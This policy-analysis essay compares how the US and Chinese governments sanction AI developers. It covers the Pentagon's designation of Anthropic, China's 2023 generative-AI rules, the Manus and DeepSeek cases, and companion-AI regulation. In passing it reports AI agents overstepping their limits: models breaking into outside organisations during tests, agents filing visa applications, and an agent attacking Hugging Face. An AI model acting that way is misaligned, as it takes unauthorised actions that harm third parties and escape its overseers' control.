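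The surviving sanction is narrower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether this covers a contractor's payroll or other office work will depend on the case. The Justice Department had already taken a narrow view of the 2010 law. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department told Lin's court the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

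Anthropic survived because a judge stopped the worst of the punishment and because its other customers were growing quickly, so its success does not mean that the punishment was designed to be mild. The Business Times notes that none of those customers accounts for more than 10% of its revenue. A start-up that earned half its money from defence contractors might not have lasted the six months or so between the designation and Lin's final ruling, which makes the episode a stronger warning to small developers than to large ones.

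### Punishment for defiance and punishment for danger

The designation suggests that Washington punishes developers more severely for defying officials than for endangering the public. The best evidence is how the government responded to two kinds of conduct by Anthropic, because comparing cases within one company avoids differences in size, politics and importance. The president and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic within days after it refused two contract terms, but when its models broke into three organisations during tests, the FTC asked it for documents and testimony.

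Michael's interview supports the same conclusion. By November the public knew about those break-ins and about the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had sent to the State Department. Asked why the company was a risk, he said that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in Lin's account. He did not mention the break-ins. A television answer is not a full statement of policy, but a buyer worried about uncontrolled AI agents would probably have brought them up.

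OpenAI has said that it bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons, yet it won a Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic lost its place. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon accepted limits that did not bind it and punished Anthropic for insisting on limits that did. If he was wrong, the two companies had similar limits and differed mainly in that Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon in public. Under either explanation, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for defying it.

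One reason to be careful with this distinction is that officials would say Anthropic's refusal was itself a danger. Trump accused the company of putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and Katsas took seriously the possibility that a restricted model could fail soldiers in battle. The Pentagon sees a defect in what Anthropic considers a safeguard, so an official could sincerely believe that he was punishing a safety failure. Even then, the distinction would survive in another form, because officials act quickly when they think a model endangers their own operations and slowly when it endangers outsiders.

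The comparison also involves different authorities. The Pentagon could act within days because buyers have broad powers to reject suppliers, while the FTC has to gather evidence that will stand up in court. The 2018 law concerns what a person may do to software, so it fits a company that restrains its model better than one that loses control of it. A developer that accidentally loses control of its agents has not obviously manipulated anything. Limited legal authority therefore explains some of the difference in speed.

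Fable 5 does not fit either category. Anthropic had not refused an order concerning that model, and nobody had reported any harm from it. The government stopped it because of what it might do and who might use it, which means danger to the public can lead to a heavy sanction when it also has a foreign element. The Hugging Face attack involved a similar ability to break into computers, but one American company had accidentally attacked another, and no export control directive followed.

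A clear test of whether national champions are protected would need a developer that obeys the Pentagon but endangers outsiders. OpenAI came close to fitting that description in July, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its portal in August. Since September, the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the 2018 law has given Hegseth a plausible basis for designating a supplier without proving malice, but he is not known to have used it against any other American developer.

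## How China treats its own developers

Weak law explains some of Washington's leniency but much less of Beijing's. Chinese regulators can remove an AI company's app from app stores, suspend its service or stop its founders from leaving the country. The courts, which the Communist Party oversees, are unlikely to get in the way. When Chinese officials spare a developer, they probably do so by choice. However, outsiders see only the punishments that become public, so it is hard for them to know whether a developer has been spared.

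### Who can punish an AI company

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online services, including generative AI. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) traces the CAC to an office in the Party's propaganda department. The CAC takes its authority from a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, which makes it more powerful than an ordinary ministry. It has also become a formidable data regulator.

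Other agencies have powers of their own. The market regulator enforces competition law. The police investigate crimes and test apps for illegal data collection, and the industry ministry can order app makers to fix their products. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, reviews foreign investments for security risks.

In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) interviewed 11,159 website platforms, warned or fined 4,046 and took down 200 apps, according to official figures in DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025). In these interviews, officials summon a company and tell it what to change. The CAC held nearly three interviews for every warning or fine, so much of its pressure probably never becomes a formal penalty. The figures cover all kinds of websites, and because they combine warnings with fines, they do not show how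 much companies paid.

The CAC worries about what people read online, while the science ministry and the NDRC are supposed to help the AI industry grow. The CAC wrote the first draft of China's generative AI rules alone in April 2023, but seven agencies, including the NDRC and the science ministry, issued the final version in July. The final version was softer, and Zhang thinks the officials who favoured growth had won the argument. This resembles the prediction that authorities are harder on a company when they have less to lose from punishing it, although here the agencies were writing a rule rather than enforcing one.

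### What the 2023 rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Zhang wrote in 2024 that no other country had required companies to get a licence before launching such services.

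The rules ban content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Companies must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated images and video, and keep what users type confidential. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

China's assessment before launch resembles the automatic block that could make Amodei's proposed American law harder to evade. But influence over public opinion triggers the Chinese assessment, so a coding tool that is dangerously good at hacking could attract less scrutiny than a chatbot that discusses history.

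The rules also exempt companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A Chinese developer whose agents did the same would probably not have broken these rules, though China's computer crime laws would still apply.

The draft that Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated was stricter on most points.

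| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what the AI produces | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | All services offered to the public | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
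| Users who break the law | Suspend or end their service | Warn them, limit functions, or suspend or end their service |
| Building profiles of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fine under these rules | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Removing the fine was the most noticeable change but one of the least important. The maximum was 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and it applied only where no other law set a penalty and the company had refused to correct a breach or had committed a serious one. Regulators can still impose fines under other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 5% of a company's annual turnover in serious cases. Both versions also let regulators suspend a service, which would hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

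The change on accuracy helped companies more. Under the draft, a company would have broken the rules if its chatbot falsely accused a real person of a crime. Under the final version, a regulator would have to decide whether the company had taken effective measures to prevent such errors, so an official who wants to be lenient can easily do so.

### Why Beijing might go easy on AI

Zhang argues that the Chinese state is not strongly committed to strict regulation because it is involved in AI in many other ways. It plans the industry and invests in its companies. It has supplied facial recognition companies with government data and bought their products for policing, transport and finance.

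She gives other reasons too. American limits on chip exports have intensified the rivalry between the two countries, which makes Beijing less willing to slow its own companies. The Chinese economy was weak in 2023, with youth unemployment above 20% in June, and the government wanted to restore investors' confidence. Harms such as discrimination and job losses had not yet threatened political stability.

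These reasons explain leniency in different ways. A police force that uses facial recognition every day depends on its supplier, so it could hold back from punishing the company. A government that relaxes its rules to revive the economy is choosing restraint, and it might tighten them again once growth recovered.

In Zhang's account, Chinese agencies and courts look to the top leadership for guidance, so they read laws for what the leaders want as well as for what companies must do. The Interim Measures call for a "tolerant and cautious" approach, which may lead officials to forgo serious penalties that the law allows. Leniency can therefore spread without any official wanting to protect a particular company. Zhang cites the E-Commerce Law as an earlier example. Officials removed most of the eight detailed data-protection provisions in its 2017 draft after technology companies lobbied against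 them.

The main weakness in her evidence is that she inferred how officials would enforce the rules largely from their wording. She wrote within a year of the measures taking effect, when officials had had little time to enforce them. She calls the signal to the industry strong, but grants that it loses some of its value in the long run because the measures are only interim. She does not think leniency is safe for the public, and warns that slow regulation could lead to accidents and even disasters.

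Zhang's earlier work suggests that leniency may not last. The Decoder summarises the pattern she describes as a relaxed phase in which companies can grow, a sudden crackdown, then another relaxed phase. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) attributes these swings to the concentration of power among a few leaders who chronically lack information.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The largest technology companies went through this cycle shortly before the AI boom. In the companies' early years, regulators gave them light penalties and rarely questioned their mergers. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft online lending rules that would require a company lending jointly with a bank to provide at least 30% of the money. The next day, the authorities suspended Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history.

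About a week later, the market regulator published draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms. It put them into force on 7 February 2021, according to Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Alibaba and Tencent received antitrust penalties, and regulators of banking, data security and education acted against other companies. By 2022 the crackdown had reduced the value of China's big technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

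Jack Ma criticised the regulators in a speech shortly before they stopped Ant's listing. The speech may explain why officials acted that week better than it explains the two years of crackdown that followed. The lending rule had a sensible purpose, since a lender that risks none of its own money has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay. The crackdown also reached private tutoring and ride-hailing, which had nothing to do with Ma's remarks.

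State support did not protect these companies once the leadership changed its mind, but their losses may have protected the AI developers that came after them. Zhang attributes the softer rules of 2023 partly to the government's wish to reassure investors frightened by the crackdown. A government can therefore punish one champion, learn only afterwards how much damage that did, and treat the next one more leniently.

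### Support with conditions

Zhang and S. Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School, call their newer theory the platform state. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, they compare the Chinese government to companies such as Uber, which owns no cars but sets the terms on which drivers and passengers meet. They argue that the state encourages private companies to enter a market, governs the competition between them and stops valuable technology from leaving China.

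DeepSeek shows that state support can come with state direction. The national AI fund holds a small voting stake in the company, and DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Wire China essay argues that widely used models that run well on Chinese hardware will increase demand for that hardware.

Beijing has let more than 400 electric-car makers leave the market since 2018. It can evidently tolerate losing individual companies, so punishing a single AI developer should do it little harm as long as that developer's rivals keep working. But if officials want the whole industry to grow, they may still be lenient with every developer. Zhang and Yang describe Beijing's regulation of generative AI as light.

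The comparison with commercial platforms works less well for safety. Uber removes dangerous drivers partly because passengers could otherwise switch to a competitor. Chinese users cannot easily switch to American chatbots. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT, and later that year Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on government orders. Domestic companies still compete with each other for users, but Beijing has removed some of the competition that might have made them more careful.

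The clearest case of exit controls is Manus, a start-up whose AI agent performs tasks such as research. Manus is not a frontier developer, because its agent runs on Western companies' models, but state media had praised it as the next DeepSeek. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites people familiar with the move who said Manus did not ask Chinese regulators for approval. Meta bought Manus that December.

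China's commerce ministry began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March regulators summoned two of Manus's co-founders to Beijing, and the authorities then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Meta said the purchase had fully complied with the law.

Some observers doubted that Beijing could enforce the order. Meta had already put Manus's technology into its products, and Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But in August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta to become independent again,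 the state newspaper China Daily reported in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

Manus's offence was selling an American company technology that Beijing regarded as Chinese. None of the agencies accused it of a safety failure. In IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, described the lesson for founders as "if you start in China, you stay in China." Beijing has also reportedly begun to require government approval for American investment in ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot.

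A government that depends on an AI company has more reason to block its sale but less reason to cancel its contracts. Blocking the sale of Manus kept the company out of a rival's hands, so the more Beijing valued Manus, the more it gained by acting. Travel bans work in the same way. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, by contrast, it lost a product it was using. A government that relies on its AI companies may therefore punish them readily for leaving but hesitate to punish them for careless work.

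### The public record

| When | Who | Reason | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Toutiao, ByteDance's news app | Inappropriate content that its algorithm recommended | Removed it from app stores temporarily and required human oversight |
| November 2020 | Ant Group | New lending rules, after Ma's criticism | Stopped its share offering |
| From 2020 | Alibaba and Tencent | Conduct that harmed competition | Imposed antitrust penalties |
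| By February 2023 | Tencent and Ant Group | Possible access to ChatGPT | Told them not to offer it |
| May 2025 | Kimi, Zhipu and 33 other apps | Illegal collection or use of personal data | Named them in public |
| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus | Sale to Meta | Barred them from leaving China |
| April 2026 | Manus and Meta | Foreign purchase of Chinese technology | Ordered them to undo the deal |

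The 2025 notice is the only entry that involves AI companies mishandling the public's data, and it carried the mildest punishment. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that a police-linked centre tested apps between 16 April and 15 May. The centre found that Kimi had collected personal information not directly related to what the app did, while Zhipu's chatbot had collected more than its users had authorised. MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025) reports that the list also included AI companion and video-editing apps, which had failed to itemise the data they collected.

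Two of China's leading AI developers appeared on the same list as makers of minor apps, which counts against the idea that the police shield national champions from public criticism. The list does not show whether officials treated the companies equally when they later checked for fixes.

A public notice can also lead to removal from app stores. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) describes how the police, the industry ministry and other bodies named further batches of 45, 57, 64, 9 and 50 apps that had collected personal information illegally, and told their makers to fix the problem or be removed. For a chatbot company, removal would cut off most new users, so even a mild notice may change its behaviour.

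### DeepSeek at home and abroad

DeepSeek is the closest Chinese equivalent to a developer that pleases its government but fails to protect its users. In January 2025, security researchers found that anyone on the internet could access one of its databases, which contained users' chat records. By mid-February, Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the chatbot over its handling of personal data, and South Korea's had halted new downloads.

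Neither country relied on DeepSeek, so their speed fits the prediction that authorities punish a developer harder when they don't depend on it. Suspicion of China may also have made them act faster. But Italy had blocked ChatGPT over privacy in 2023, so at least one of the two regulators had already done the same to an American company.

Chinese regulators had legal grounds to act against DeepSeek over its exposed database, since the Interim Measures require companies to keep what users type confidential. Whether any of them did so is unknown. DeepSeek was probably not on the list of apps in the May 2025 notice, because headlines about it named Kimi and Zhipu but not DeepSeek, by then the most famous AI company in China. But the list is poor evidence of how officials responded to the exposure, because the police tested those apps months after the database came to light. If the CAC summoned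 DeepSeek's managers, the public might never have heard about it, since it would have been one of thousands of interviews that year.

The state did not invest in DeepSeek until 2026, so ownership cannot explain any leniency in 2025. National pride might, since the company had just shown that a Chinese laboratory could compete with American ones. Ownership could make regulators less willing to punish the company from now on, but the state can also use its votes to press privately for better security. Outsiders would then find it even harder to tell whether anyone had corrected a failure.

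Dependence in the strict sense is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek than for the American developers that supply the Pentagon, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. A government office that runs a copy on its own computers could keep using it even if the CAC suspended DeepSeek's app. It would lose only the improvements the company might have made. If Beijing does protect DeepSeek, it is more likely to be protecting the company's prestige and its future models.

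### How secrecy limits the answer

In the cases that became public, Beijing punished defiance and attempts to leave far more severely than careless handling of users' data. It also acted early over content, taking down Toutiao two years before the wider crackdown began. None of the penalties described above was for a model that helped criminals or escaped its developer's control.

Content breaches are easy to see because anyone can take a screenshot of what a chatbot wrote, but the public cannot see a failed test inside a laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing punished 20 content breaches and 20 safety failures in a year, and that outsiders heard about nine in ten of the content cases but only one in ten of the safety cases. They would count 18 punishments for content and two for safety, and conclude that officials cared nine times as much about content, even though officials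 had treated both alike.

The failures of American AI developers have come to light in ways that scarcely exist in China. Independent researchers found some of the incidents involving AI agents before the companies disclosed them, a non-profit sued OpenAI, and Congress ordered tests of the main chatbots. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would respond to a major AI security incident by closing itself off and not sharing what had happened.

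Secrecy also makes punishment a weaker deterrent. Chinese founders know what Beijing did to Manus, and officials wanted them to know. If the CAC privately forced a laboratory to rebuild its security, that laboratory would learn from it, but its competitors might repeat the mistake. Officials choose which cases to publicise, so published cases are better evidence of what they want to deter than of everything they punish.

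The Chinese government counts political instability as a danger to public safety, so an official who takes down an app for its content may sincerely believe he is preventing harm. The Pentagon similarly described Anthropic's refusal as a danger to soldiers. In both countries, however, officials acted on a danger to the state.

### New rules and talks with Washington

In an exception to this pattern, the CAC and four other agencies issued regulations on 10 April 2026 for AI services that imitate human companions. A University of Cologne blog calls them the first national rules specifically for such services and says that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

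The rules took effect on 15 July. That month the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable their customised humanlike agents. Two of the country's largest technology companies gave up a feature to comply with rules meant largely to protect users' emotional health. This is stronger evidence than anything in the table that Beijing will restrain its champions for the public's sake. But officials risked little by restricting companion chatbots, which matter little to China's contest with the United States. A rule that delayed DeepSeek's next model would be a harder test of Beijing's willingness to restrain its champions.

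China may eventually adopt a broader law. In June 2025 representatives to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, proposed one that would classify AI systems by risk and define legal duties from development onwards, according to HSF Kramer. Those duties would cover internal tests, which the Interim Measures do not. The proposal would also support innovation, so it might not be stricter in practice.

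Beijing has refused to slow its developers down in step with the American ones. After Amodei's September essay on pacing, a China Daily opinion article called his idea a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, took the extreme risks of AI seriously in an essay but hinted that American laboratories were hypocrites. Schaefer thinks China does worry about AI but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would not slow down either, so each government can use the other's refusal to justify sparing its own companies.

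The open release of Chinese models limits what Beijing can achieve by punishing their developers later. Schaefer estimates that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, Beijing can fine or close the company that made it, but it cannot take back the copies. To be effective, a sanction would have to come before the release. Schaefer thinks only a serious security incident could persuade Beijing to reconsider how it manages these releases.

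When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which were due to begin in November. Axios reported that the US had also announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. Such a channel could give each government an early warning, but it would not oblige either to punish the developer responsible or tell the public. To use it, an official would also have to admit to his country's main rival that one of its champions had lost control of a model.
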